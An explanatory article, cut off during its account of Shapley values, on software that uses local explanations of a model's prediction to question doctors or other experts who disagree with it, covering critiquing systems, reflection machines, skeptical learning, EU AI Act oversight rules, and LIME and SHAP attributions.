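# Using Local Explanations of a Model's Decision to Question an Expert Who Disagrees with It

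## The situation and the terms needed to describe it

Hospitals, courts and other institutions use software that predicts how a case will turn out, and the professionals who decide those cases sometimes disagree with it. Usually the software then shows the professional its prediction, perhaps with an explanation. Less commonly, it uses the explanation to form a question: it identifies which facts of the case pushed the prediction away from the professional's decision, then asks about one of them. The technique has roots in medical computing of the early 1980s, and researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen developed its present form from 2022 onwards.

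A hypothetical 71-year-old patient has an oxygen saturation of 91%, while healthy adults usually have 95% or more. The patient breathes 24 times a minute, which is fast, has no fever, and lives with a carer. A model trained on the records of earlier patients gives a probability of 0.69 that this patient needs hospital admission. The doctor, who has not seen that figure, decides to send the patient home.

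At this point, nobody knows whether the model or the doctor is right. Even if the probability of 0.69 is correct, about three in ten patients like this one do not need a bed, and the doctor may have good reason to think this patient is one of them. Or the doctor may have overlooked the oxygen reading at the end of a long shift.

### The terms

The expert is the person who makes the decision and is responsible for it. Here that is the doctor. In a courtroom it would be the judge, not an expert witness. The model is the trained predictor whose output the software compares with the expert's decision. A decision-support system is software that gives an expert a prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to the expert. The same model can be part of such a system, where the doctor sees its output of 0.69, or its output can be hidden from the doctor and used only to prompt a question.

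A local explanation is an account, produced after the model is trained, of why the model gave its output for one case. The factors that matter in that case may differ from those that matter overall. For example, a model may rely heavily on age across ten thousand patients but hardly at all on age for one of them.

Two kinds of local explanation are used most. The first is an attribution, a signed number for each feature (each recorded fact about the case) that shows how far the feature moved the model's output and in which direction. The oxygen reading would probably get a positive number, towards admission, and the absence of fever a negative one. Since the doctor chose to send the patient home, the oxygen reading is an opposing feature, one that moved the model away from the expert's decision. If the doctor had chosen to admit, the same number would have supported the doctor's decision.

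A counterfactual is a small change to the case that would change the model's output. For instance, the model might have favoured sending the patient home if the saturation had been 95% and everything else had been the same.

Attributions and counterfactuals describe the model's computation and don't establish what is happening in the patient's lungs. They can also describe that computation incorrectly, since most explanation methods approximate the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what the model computed.

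### The procedure

With those terms in hand, the whole method fits in six steps:

1. The expert records a decision, and the software compares it with the model's output for the same case.
2. If they differ, the software applies a rule, fixed in advance, for whether the difference deserves a question.
3. The software computes a local explanation and picks out the opposing features.
4. It selects one of them.
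5. It puts that feature to the expert as a question with no recommendation in it, such as "What part did the low oxygen reading play in your decision?"
6. The expert answers, and then keeps the decision or changes it.

A change of decision at the last step is called a switch. The computing in these steps is mostly mechanical. The hard part is choosing at each step what the question is for, and the people who developed the idea did not all want the same thing from it.

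### From critiquing systems to reflection machines

Many early medical computer systems took in the facts about a patient and produced a diagnosis or a treatment. Perry Miller, who taught anaesthesiology at Yale, wanted the physician to propose a plan first. In *Critiquing Anesthetic Management*, Miller (1983) presented ATTENDING, a program that critiqued a physician's own plan for an anaesthetic by discussing its risks and the trade-offs between them. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) argued that systems that simulate a physician's reasoning in effect try to tell physicians how to practise, and that a system that avoided this would have social, medical and legal advantages. At that stage, anaesthesia residents were using ATTENDING experimentally as part of their training.

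Programs of this type became known as critiquing systems, or critics. One of them, the cancer-treatment adviser ONCOCIN, came close to the six steps above. *Design Critiquing Systems* (Robbins, 1998), a survey of the field, quotes the ONCOCIN developers' definition of a critique as an explanation of the significant differences between the plan the system would have proposed and the plan the user proposed. ONCOCIN used the doctor's plan only to select which parts of its own plan needed explaining. The first half of the modern procedure is the same, except that a trained model replaces the expert system and a list of opposing features replaces the explanation of differences.

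Robbins, who wrote about tools for software designers, sorted the feedback of critics by what it does. Feedback can report errors, point out gaps, suggest alternatives or offer rules of thumb. In Argo/UML, a drawing tool for software designs, a critic for incompleteness fires when the designer has added a component but not yet named it, and a critic for correctness fires when components inherit from one another in a circle. The Radboud researchers later borrowed from this classification for their first prototype. One module compares the user's answer with the decision-support system's, another compares the user's answer with the facts of the case, and a third looks for an alternative.

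Robbins distinguished two assumptions about what analysis is for. Under the "authoritative" assumption, a tool proves that a design has or lacks some well-defined property, and its result is final. Under the "informative" assumption, designers normally make their own decisions, and the tool alerts them to possible problems, including ones it cannot prove. A probability of 0.69 can support only informative feedback.

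Later medical critiquing systems could be more authoritative because they were based on written guidelines. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes ASTI 3, which checks prescriptions against five guidelines on cardiovascular risk and explains in text why the physician should not prescribe a treatment that the guidelines do not recommend. Another system, DiscovErr, comments on the treatment of type 2 diabetes. According to *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance*, two diabetes experts both considered 89% of its comments important, and one of them considered a further 8% important. This is a good result, but the researchers note that they measured agreement about the comments, not about the best therapy.

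When a critic like ASTI 3 objects to a decision, it can cite a guideline that the physician can look up. A model trained on past cases supplies only a probability and, with an explanation method, a list of the features that moved it. The fact that a low oxygen reading changed the probability is not by itself a reason to admit a patient. This seems to be the best argument for asking the physician a question where ASTI 3 would raise an objection.

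The Radboud group made the question central. The small 2022 prototype scored several candidate questions and showed the user one. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) then set out the idea for medicine. A reflection machine answers an expert's decision with questions about it instead of a recommendation. The software searches for data that fit the decision badly and asks about those. The paper describes this as thinking "against" the human, whereas a decision-support system thinks "for" them.

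Haselager and colleagues give the example of a 40-year-old man who has had low back pain for over a year. A decision-support system estimates his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the orthopaedic surgeon sends him to a combined physical and psychological programme. The pain persists, and a physiotherapist on the programme wonders whether he has spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirms it, and three months after an operation his symptoms are gone. Haselager and colleagues suggest that a reflection machine could have done what the physiotherapist did, but earlier.

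In the back-pain case, the surgeon accepted the machine's recommendation, and both were wrong. In the admission case, the doctor with the 71-year-old patient disagreed with the model. The same kind of question therefore slows down an expert who reached an independent conclusion, rather than one who accepted a recommendation.

Haselager and colleagues list three things a question can draw on: the weakest evidence for the expert's decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence, such as a useful test that nobody has run. Opposing features are a natural source of the strongest evidence for the alternative. They are little help with missing evidence, because without a test result, a method has nothing to assign a number to.

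The group's later work made the link to local explanations explicit. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) compute how much each feature contributed to a prediction and give these contributions to a language model, which uses them to write a question. They chose questions over showing clinicians the contributions directly because they think an explanation leads the reader backwards from the result to the data, whereas a clinician making a decision needs help reasoning forwards about the options and their consequences. They also cite studies in which explanations increased overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

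### Correcting a mistake and keeping the expert engaged

A question about the oxygen reading can serve two purposes. If the doctor overlooked the 91% or gave it too little weight, the question can correct the mistake by drawing attention to the reading before the patient leaves. It can also keep the doctor engaged with the decision. A doctor who had sound reasons for sending the patient home states them and can then better defend the decision. In Haselager and colleagues' account, the physician may switch to the other option, or may reaffirm the first one and trust it more because of the extra reasoning.

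These purposes call for different designs. Someone who wants correction will have the software ask only when the expert is probably wrong, focus on the most damaging feature, and count switches from wrong to right. For that purpose, questioning a doctor who was right wastes time and risks talking them out of a good decision. For someone who wants engagement, a question is useful if it helps a doctor give a better account of a correct decision. The software should then also question doctors who agree with the model, since that is where unthinking acceptance happens.

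The conflict gets worse with use. If the software asks questions only when the doctor and the model disagree, doctors will soon notice the pattern and infer from any question about a low oxygen reading that the model would admit the patient. A tired doctor can then avoid the question by admitting the patient. If the model is better than the doctors at such cases, accuracy rises and correction seems to work. But the doctors have begun to follow a recommendation that the software never openly made, and they will also follow it when the model is wrong. Haselager and colleagues also concede that a reflection machine adds its designers to the people behind a decision, and so may create new gaps in responsibility. Whoever writes the rule for choosing which feature to ask about has some influence over what the doctor thinks about next.

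Asking the expert a question after every decision would hide whether the model agreed, but many of the questions would be about decisions that were fine, and people stop reading questions that always appear.

The choice of purpose also determines what counts as evidence that the method works. Haselager and colleagues want separate tests of human oversight, of the accuracy and efficiency of decisions, and of the expert's experience. Fischer and colleagues think evaluations have focused too much on accuracy and too little on the process, and they propose a questionnaire with items such as whether the system helped the person compare options. But a doctor can feel engaged and still send home a patient who should have been admitted. If the questions made doctors more reflective but their decisions worse, the questions would be hard to defend to patients.

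Clinicians may not value the engagement much. Fischer and colleagues showed a prototype with five questions to six spine specialists, who generally doubted that the questions would help them reflect, because they already considered those factors routinely or thought them not very important. They saw more use for the questions as reminders when they were losing concentration, or for novices who might otherwise rely on the prediction. Reminding a tired clinician is closer to correction than to reflection. A study of six people and one prototype is too small to settle the matter, but the participants knew this kind of decision support from their own practice.

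### The oversight rule in the EU AI Act

A legal argument also supports engagement. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Paragraph 4(b) of the consolidated text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. It singles out decision-support systems, which provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Under paragraph 4(d), overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

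Haselager and colleagues want to derive design requirements for reflection machines from EU rules of this kind. This fits the spirit of Article 14, but the article does not mention questions, and it calls for awareness of overreliance without guaranteeing that overreliance will fall. There is also no settled compliance test for providers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to over-rely.

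Questioning only doctors who disagree with the model raises a further difficulty. A doctor who sees the 0.69 and sends the patient home anyway is using the freedom that paragraph 4(d) protects, not over-relying on the model. Software that questions only such doctors does not obviously serve paragraph 4(b) and could work against it. A provider who wants to cite Article 14 in support of a reflection machine should make it question doctors who agree with the model too.

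The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates.

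The date that would apply to the invented admission model depends on how the law classifies it. Annex III covers emergency patient triage, while software that counts as a medical device can fall under Annex I. For products under Annex I, the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Systems already on the market before the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

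## Deciding when a disagreement deserves a question

### Why the expert decides first

Software can detect a disagreement only if the doctor has recorded a decision before seeing the model's output. A doctor who sees 0.69 first may adjust their own estimate towards it without noticing, which psychologists call anchoring, and this leaves no independent decision to compare with the model's. Some doctors may also match the model on purpose. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, anticipate that physicians will let the software propose its diagnosis first and then work backwards to a matching one. One of their remedies is software that only reacts to what the doctor has already proposed.

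*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) varied when 19 veterinary radiologists saw a model's output. They all read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven saw the output alongside the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise.

Radiologists who saw the model's output from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who decided first. The difference looks small partly because most findings were absent in any given dog, which made agreement easy. When the model flagged a finding as present, the first group marked it 71% of the time and the second 65%. With so few readers, this difference is significant only at the lenient 10% level the researchers had chosen.

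Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. When the model was wrong about these, the radiologists who decided first were right 66% of the time, against 62% for the others. When the model was right, they did slightly worse, 94% against 96%. Deciding first therefore reduced the harm from the model's errors somewhat, but also some of the benefit of its correct outputs. Overall accuracy (90% and 91%) and time spent (about 190 seconds per image on average) hardly differed between the two groups.

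The radiologists who decided before seeing the model's output rarely revised their diagnoses, which is a problem for anyone who wants to question experts afterwards. They changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5% of those that differed from the output. They found the output useful for 17% of images, against 36% in the other group. People tend to treat a recorded decision as a commitment and keep to it. Fogliato and colleagues showed the radiologists only the model's output, so a question might change more diagnoses, but it would also come after the expert had committed to one.

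Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with lay participants, which had mixed results. Green and Chen found that deciding before seeing the model's advice made participants marginally more accurate, Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and Fogliato found no effect of order in an earlier experiment.

Physicians do revise their judgments when they can revise them by degrees. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians in Vienna to rate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients, showed them a computed probability, and let them rate again. The median physician rating moved a third of the way towards the advice. In 30% of cases it did not change. Showing the most influential factors behind the advice made no significant difference.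 Every physician gave a rating before seeing the advice, so the study can't show how that order affected the results, but it suggests that adjusting a probability is easier than reversing a yes-or-no decision.

Deciding first doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *Nothing works without the doctor* (Samhammer, Roller and colleagues, 2022), 14 physicians predicted complications after kidney transplants, first alone and then with a model's recommendations. Their performance did not improve, even though the model outperformed them. In interviews afterwards, one physician worried that younger colleagues would rely on the software before they had developed their own instinct. That worry is a reason to decide first, though the benefit would not show up in accuracy figures, at least not for some years.

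### What the disagreement is about

The doctor has said "send home" and the model has produced a score of 0.69. Someone has to choose a threshold before the software can compare the two. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the model flagged a finding at 0.6 or above. At that threshold the admission model disagrees with the doctor, but at 0.7 it would agree about the same patient.

The doctor also has a threshold, usually an unstated one. Admitting the patient is the better choice when

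p × (harm of a missed admission) > (1 − p) × (harm of an unneeded admission),

where p is the probability that the patient needs a bed. If a missed admission is three times as bad as an unneeded one, the threshold is 0.25. At p = 0.69, sending the patient home makes sense only if an unneeded admission is more than 2.23 times as bad as a missed one. That would be strange for most patients. It is less strange for an older person who could catch an infection on the ward and whose carer can bring them back tonight.

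So the doctor may think the probability is really 0.2, or may accept 0.69 and weigh the harms differently. The physicians in Laxar and colleagues' study also decided whether each patient should go to intensive care, given a shortage of beds. In a statistical model fitted to their decisions, a patient with a rated survival chance of 51% had an even chance of admission, and the chance of admission rose from 5% to 95% as the rating rose from 30% to 71%. Within that range, patients with the same rating were sometimes admitted and sometimes not.

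A question about the oxygen reading is appropriate when a doctor's probability is too low. A doctor who instead weighs the harms differently will answer that they already know the reading is low. To tell the two apart, the software needs the doctor's probability as well as the decision, and people may not estimate it carefully. Fogliato and colleagues gave their radiologists a slider for the likelihood of each finding, and about three quarters of the estimates stayed at the default of 0%, though the radiologists surely meant some of those.

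The doctor and the model can also reach the same decision for different reasons. Suppose the doctor admits the patient because the carer is exhausted, while the model's output depends mostly on the oxygen reading. Comparing the decisions would not reveal this difference, and the ward may overlook the patient's breathing. Software could detect the difference only if it also collected the doctor's reasons in a form it could compare with an attribution.

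Real disagreements often mix these types. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, and the doctor prefers to watch and wait. Clinical guidelines allow either. The patient has told the doctor about bad experiences with blood thinners, so the doctor has information that the system lacks. The doctor may also weigh the risk of a bleed against the risk of a clot differently.

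### Who is more likely to be right

For a yes/no question with a definite answer, such as whether the patient needs a bed, a disagreement means that exactly one side is right. Let a be the expert's accuracy and m the model's, and assume for now that their errors are independent. The expert is right and the model wrong in a share a(1 − m) of all cases. The model is right and the expert wrong in a share m(1 − a). Among the cases where they differ, then,

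P(expert right) = a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + m(1 − a)].

If an expert is right 85% of the time and the model 80% of the time, they differ in 29 cases out of 100, and the expert is right in 17 of those, or 59%. An expert who is usually right therefore has little better than even odds of being right when the two differ. If the model's accuracy is 90% instead, they differ in 22 cases and the expert is right in 8.5 of those, or 39%, so the model is more likely to be right.

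These are averages over all disagreements, and an output of 0.69 is less confident than many. For the invented patient, it is better to start from the model's own probability, which puts the odds of needing a bed at 0.69/0.31, or 2.23. If the doctor is right 85% of the time both for patients who need a bed and for those who don't, the doctor sends home 15% of the patients who need one and 85% of those who don't. The decision to send this patient home therefore multiplies the odds by 0.15/0.85. This lowers them to 0.39, a probability of about 0.28 that the patient needs a bed. The formula above gives the same answer with m = 0.69. The model's probability would have to exceed 0.85 for the model to be more likely than the doctor to be right.

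The doctor is probably right, but sending the patient home could still be the worse choice. If a missed admission is three times as bad as an unneeded one, the threshold for admitting is 0.25, and the patient's probability of needing admission is 0.28. Asking only when the model is more likely to be right would therefore be a bad rule wherever one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

The figure depends on which errors the doctor tends to make. A cautious doctor might send home only 5% of those who need a bed and 75% of those who don't. When this doctor sends a patient home, the decision is stronger evidence, and the probability that the patient needs a bed falls to 0.13.

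The weakest assumption is that the doctor's decision is independent evidence. The 91%, the fast breathing and the absence of fever were available to both the doctor and the model. If the doctor relied only on facts that the model had already used well, the decision would add nothing and the probability would stay at 0.69. The 0.28 is correct only if the decision is separate evidence, for instance because the doctor watched the patient cross the room without getting breathless. The true probability is probably between the two figures. Models can also learn experts' mistakes, because experts often supply their training labels.

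In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the radiologists' errors were far from independent of the model's. Radiologists who decided before seeing the model's answer, and hardly ever revised, were right 94% of the time when the model was right and 66% when it was wrong. If the errors were independent, the two rates would be equal. Much of the difference must come from images that are easy or hard for everybody.

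Shared errors make disagreements rarer and make the more accurate side more likely to be right when they occur. If the 85% expert and the 80% model from the earlier example make errors independently, both are wrong in 3 cases out of 100. If both are wrong in 8, they differ in only 19 cases, and the expert is right in 12 of those, or 63%. An institution can review past cases where its doctors and the model differed and count how often each was right. This requires following up patients who were sent home, because the count would otherwise omit those who should have been admitted.

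### Choosing a trigger

Software could ask a question after every decision, but with the 85%-accurate expert it would ask 100 questions to cover 15 wrong decisions. If the expert's and model's errors are independent, asking only when the expert disagrees with the 80%-accurate model would take 29 questions and cover 12 of the 15. With the 90%-accurate model, it would take 22 questions and cover 13 or 14. On these numbers, disagreement is an efficient trigger, at least for someone who wants to correct mistakes.

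Asking only about confident disagreements reduces the number of questions further, but someone must choose a cut-off. At 0.85, the software would not ask about the invented patient. A cut-off that took account of the harms would be lower. Whatever the cut-off, the model's probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about 69% of patients given a probability of 0.69 do need a bed. An overconfident model would often question doctors with little reason.

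The software could also ask a question when a doctor decides unusually fast. This trigger needs no model, so it would work even when the doctor and the model share an error, and the question would reveal nothing about the model's output. But speed is a poor measure of carelessness. The physicians in Laxar and colleagues' study spent a median of 198 seconds on their first patient and 152 on their last, which could be due to fatigue or just practice. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the fastest radiologist averaged slightly more than a minute per image and the slowest more than six. Any time limit would have to be relative to the doctor's own habits and the difficulty of the case.

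### Skeptical learning

Researchers who collect labels from people have worked out the confident-disagreement trigger in most detail. In skeptical learning, a machine learns from a person's labels and contests a label only when the machine's estimated reliability is high enough compared with the person's. Mattia Zeni and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 for phone apps that repeatedly ask people where they are, and that tired users answer incorrectly.

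*Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2020) describes how the original version worked. It estimated how much to trust the machine from the amount of training data and the machine's reported confidence, and how much to trust the user from the number of user mistakes it had caught. At first it accepted every label. It used a random forest, a model that tends to be overconfident about cases unlike those it has seen, so it could keep challenging users no matter how good their record was.

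Their replacement uses Gaussian processes, which attach to each prediction an uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data. When the labels differ, the machine challenges the user with probability

γ = Φ(δ/σ),

where δ is the difference between the scores of the machine's label and the user's, σ is the uncertainty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. With δ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 the chance of a challenge is 98%. With σ = 5, far from anything in the training data, it is 54%. It can't fall below a half, because the machine's label is by definition the one with the highest score. That may be tolerable for a phone app, which in this design also asks for labels only some of the time. In a clinic, a machine with almost no relevant experience ought to stay quiet more often than that.

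*Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs* (2022) uses a simpler measure, the probability the machine gives its top label minus the probability it gives the user's label. For the invented patient, this is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. The measure does not account for either party's past performance.

FRANK, which Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2025), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, describe, does take it into account. The system learns from a person who is deciding cases one by one, such as credit applications. It runs its checks in a fixed order. If a supervisor's rule covers the case, the rule settles it. Otherwise FRANK looks for an earlier case that was identical except perhaps for a sensitive attribute such as sex, and if the decisions conflict, the user must change one of them. Only when no such case exists does it compare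 the user's decision with the model's, using

skepticism = c(model's label) × r(model) − c(user's label) × r(user).

Here c is the model's confidence in a label, and r is how often that party's past proposals of that label became the final decision. If skepticism exceeds a threshold, the system suggests its own label and explains it if the user wants. The user may refuse the suggestion.

Suppose r is 0.80 for the model and 0.85 for the doctor. Skepticism about sending the invented patient home is then 0.69 × 0.80 − 0.31 × 0.85 = 0.29, far above the 0.05 that Mazzoni and colleagues used in their experiments. Even a doctor with a perfect record would be challenged, at 0.24. Yet the calculation from odds gave the doctor the better chance of being right. The two results conflict because FRANK multiplies the doctor's record by the model's own confidence in the doctor's label, so the doctor's term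 can't exceed 0.31, even if the doctor has information that the model lacks.

The records are also questionable because r counts acceptance, not correctness. A user who refuses every suggestion keeps a perfect record, while a compliant user improves the model's record with each concession and so receives more challenges.

Mazzoni and colleagues tested FRANK only on simulated users. One of these, an absent-minded expert who was right 75% of the time and accepted suggestions at random, reached 86% accuracy on promotion decisions with FRANK and 82% with ordinary skeptical learning. But on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, a simulated expert who was always right but gave in to every challenge ended up right only 52% of the time with both FRANK and skeptical learning.

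Real users were less compliant. Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025), in *Help the machine to help you*, ran skeptical learning for four weeks on the phones of students in Trento. The app asked for the student's location every half hour, and during the second and third weeks it sent its challenges each evening at seven. On most days, students left more than half of the challenges unanswered. When they answered, they accepted the machine's label 25% of the time. The model predicted locations no better than one trained without any challenges.

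The researchers point out that these students were mostly consistent, and that Zeni and colleagues had already found the method useful for inattentive or predictable users but neither useful nor harmful for reliable ones. Frustration may also have led some students to reject correct challenges.

Skeptical learning treats a person's second answer as final. This is reasonable when students report their location, because they usually know where they were. It is much less justified in medicine, because asking a doctor to think again does not tell them whether the patient needs a hospital bed. FRANK's model also learns from the same person it questions, so its disagreement is mainly a sign that the person has departed from their own habits. That is useful to know, but the model will not alert a doctor to a bad habit.

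### Whether the model counts as a peer

Philosophers have a related debate about how a doctor should respond to disagreement. On the equal-weight view, if someone equally competent, with the same evidence, reaches a different conclusion, you should become less confident in your own. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, accept this view for disagreements between physicians. A physician in charge who rejects a colleague's second opinion has to justify doing so, and the two can settle the matter by exchanging reasons.

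Kempt and Nagel argue that a model can't be a peer in this sense because it doesn't reach its output through reasons that anyone could challenge. The physician must then either follow a recommendation they can't confirm or reject it without being able to say what is wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the physician needs to do nothing more if the model confirms their diagnosis, but should get a second opinion from another human if the model's output deviates too far from it.

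Others would give the model more authority. Pozzi and colleagues discuss a 2020 paper by Grote and Berens in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence. Grote and Berens think it is hard to know how much weight the algorithm deserves without knowing how it reached its output. But because it probably learned from several expert clinicians, they say "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice". Pozzi and colleagues object that deferring can turn into overreliance, and that a doctor must be able to give the patient reasons. They also doubt that the usual criteria for a peer, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, apply to software.

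Much of this doesn't need to be settled before deciding whether to ask a question. A surprising thermometer reading is a reason to check, even though a thermometer isn't anybody's peer. The decision depends on how often the model is right when it differs from the doctor. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the formula gives each side 50%, which matches the equal-weight view without assuming that the model reasons. Grote and Berens' argument for deference is also weaker by this measure, because a model that learned from clinicians' opinions may combine their expertise but has probably picked up their errors too.

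Kempt and Nagel are right that an exchange of reasons is missing when a model disagrees with a doctor, and a local explanation provides only part of it. An attribution can show that the oxygen reading moved the output, but a doctor who explains why that reading doesn't worry them gets no reply.

### Errors that agreement hides

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, the inquiry ends when the physician and the model agree. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, argue instead for a symmetrical burden of proof, which would require a doctor who agrees with the model to justify that decision too. In the back-pain example from Haselager and colleagues, the surgeon agreed with the decision-support system, so a rule triggered only by disagreement would have left the decision unquestioned.

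The number of errors hidden this way depends on how often the expert and the model are wrong on the same cases, so a disagreement trigger finds fewer errors as the model comes closer to copying its experts. In 100 cases, the 85% expert makes 15 errors. With the 80% model, the trigger misses 3 of them if the two make errors independently, but 8 if both are wrong in 8 of the 100 cases.

When there are more than two options, the person and the model can disagree and both be wrong. The students in Trento rejected the machine's label in 75% of the challenges they answered. In a fifth of those rejections, or about 15% of answered challenges, they also abandoned their own first answer and chose a third location. They could not have done so if the question had offered only the two original labels.

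The software can recover some of the hidden errors by also asking about a random sample of agreements. Suppose it asks about all 29 disagreements and 29 of the 71 agreements. A question is then equally likely to follow an agreement or a disagreement, so it reveals much less about the model's output. If the doctor's and the model's errors are independent, the 29 extra questions reach about one more wrong decision. That is a lot of extra questions if the only aim is to correct mistakes. If the doctor and the model are both wrong in 8 cases, there are 81 agreements to sample from, and 29 questions reach about three of those errors. The software still has something to ask about when the two agree, because some features can count against the shared decision. If both had favoured sending the patient home, the low oxygen reading would still have pushed the model's output towards admission.

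## Finding the features that speak against the expert

Once the software has decided to ask a question, it has to choose what to ask about. Most explanation methods are meant for people who want to know what produced a model's output. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) reverses an existing list that matches users' questions to explanation methods, so that an explanation supplies a question such as "Is it relevant to focus on factor x?" When an expert and a model disagree, x should be an opposing feature.

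### A model that needs no explanation method

Suppose the admission model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of predictor. It works in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which a probability of 0.5 becomes 0 and higher probabilities become positive. One way to write its calculation starts from a baseline, the model's average output over past patients, which here is −0.4. Each feature then adds

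weight × (this patient's value − the average value).

If the weight for oxygen saturation is −0.26 per percentage point and past patients averaged 95.2%, a reading of 91% adds −0.26 × (91 − 95.2), or about 1.1. In the same way, the breathing rate adds 0.6 and the patient's age 0.5, while the absence of fever takes away 0.7 and the carer 0.3. The total is

−0.4 + 1.1 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.8,

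which is a probability of 0.69.

These contributions are the attributions. The doctor chose to send the patient home, so the opposing features are the three with positive contributions. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, and the low saturation alone triples the odds of admission. The last two columns of the table show what the model would output if that one feature had its average value and so contributed nothing.

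| Feature | Attribution | Multiplies the odds by | Log-odds if reset | Probability if reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation 91% | +1.1 | 3.0 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Breathing rate 24 | +0.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Age 71 | +0.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| No fever | −0.7 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Lives with a carer | −0.3 | 0.74 | 1.1 | 0.75 |

If the model admits a patient whenever the probability is above 0.5, resetting the saturation reverses its decision, while resetting only the breathing rate or only the age does not. But resetting those two together also brings the total to −0.3, so the saturation isn't the only possible explanation for why the model disagrees with the doctor.

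The result of this test depends on the threshold, although the attributions do not. At 0.6, resetting any one of the three opposing features would reverse the decision. At 0.25, the threshold for a hospital that considers a missed admission three times as bad as an unneeded one, even resetting two of them would not reverse it.

### LIME

Random forests and neural networks have no fixed weight for each feature, so the software has to estimate attributions by experiment. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour around one case. It works as follows:

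1. Describe the case as a list of components that can be on or off. For a patient, "off" could mean replacing a reading with an average one.
2. Make thousands of copies of the case, each with some components switched off at random.
3. Run the complicated model on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
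5. Choose at most K components and find the linear model g that minimises the weighted squared error, Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the complicated model.

The coefficients of g are the attributions. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. If the doctor had ruled out flu, sneezing and headache would be the opposing features.

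The method is quick enough to use while a doctor waits. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining an image classifier's prediction took about ten minutes.

LIME needs two changes for this use. As published, it explains a probability, so the software has to fit g to the log-odds instead to produce numbers like those in the table. LIME also explains each possible output separately and may choose a different set of K features for each. With three or more options, a feature can then have a number for the model's option but none for the expert's, so the two options can't be compared on that feature. Fitting g directly to the difference between the two options solves this.

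For the logistic regression above, LIME would recover the attributions in the table, because a linear model can match another linear model exactly. For a more complicated model, its attributions depend on σ, which controls how much of the model's behaviour counts as local.

### Shapley values

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to features under the name SHAP. Imagine revealing the patient's features to the model one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. The credit can depend on which features came earlier, so the method averages it over every possible order. For feature i among M features,

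φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With five features there are 120 orderings, but only 16 sets S for each feature. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as features are added, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

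The property that matters most here is that the attributions always sum to the output minus the baseline:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M,

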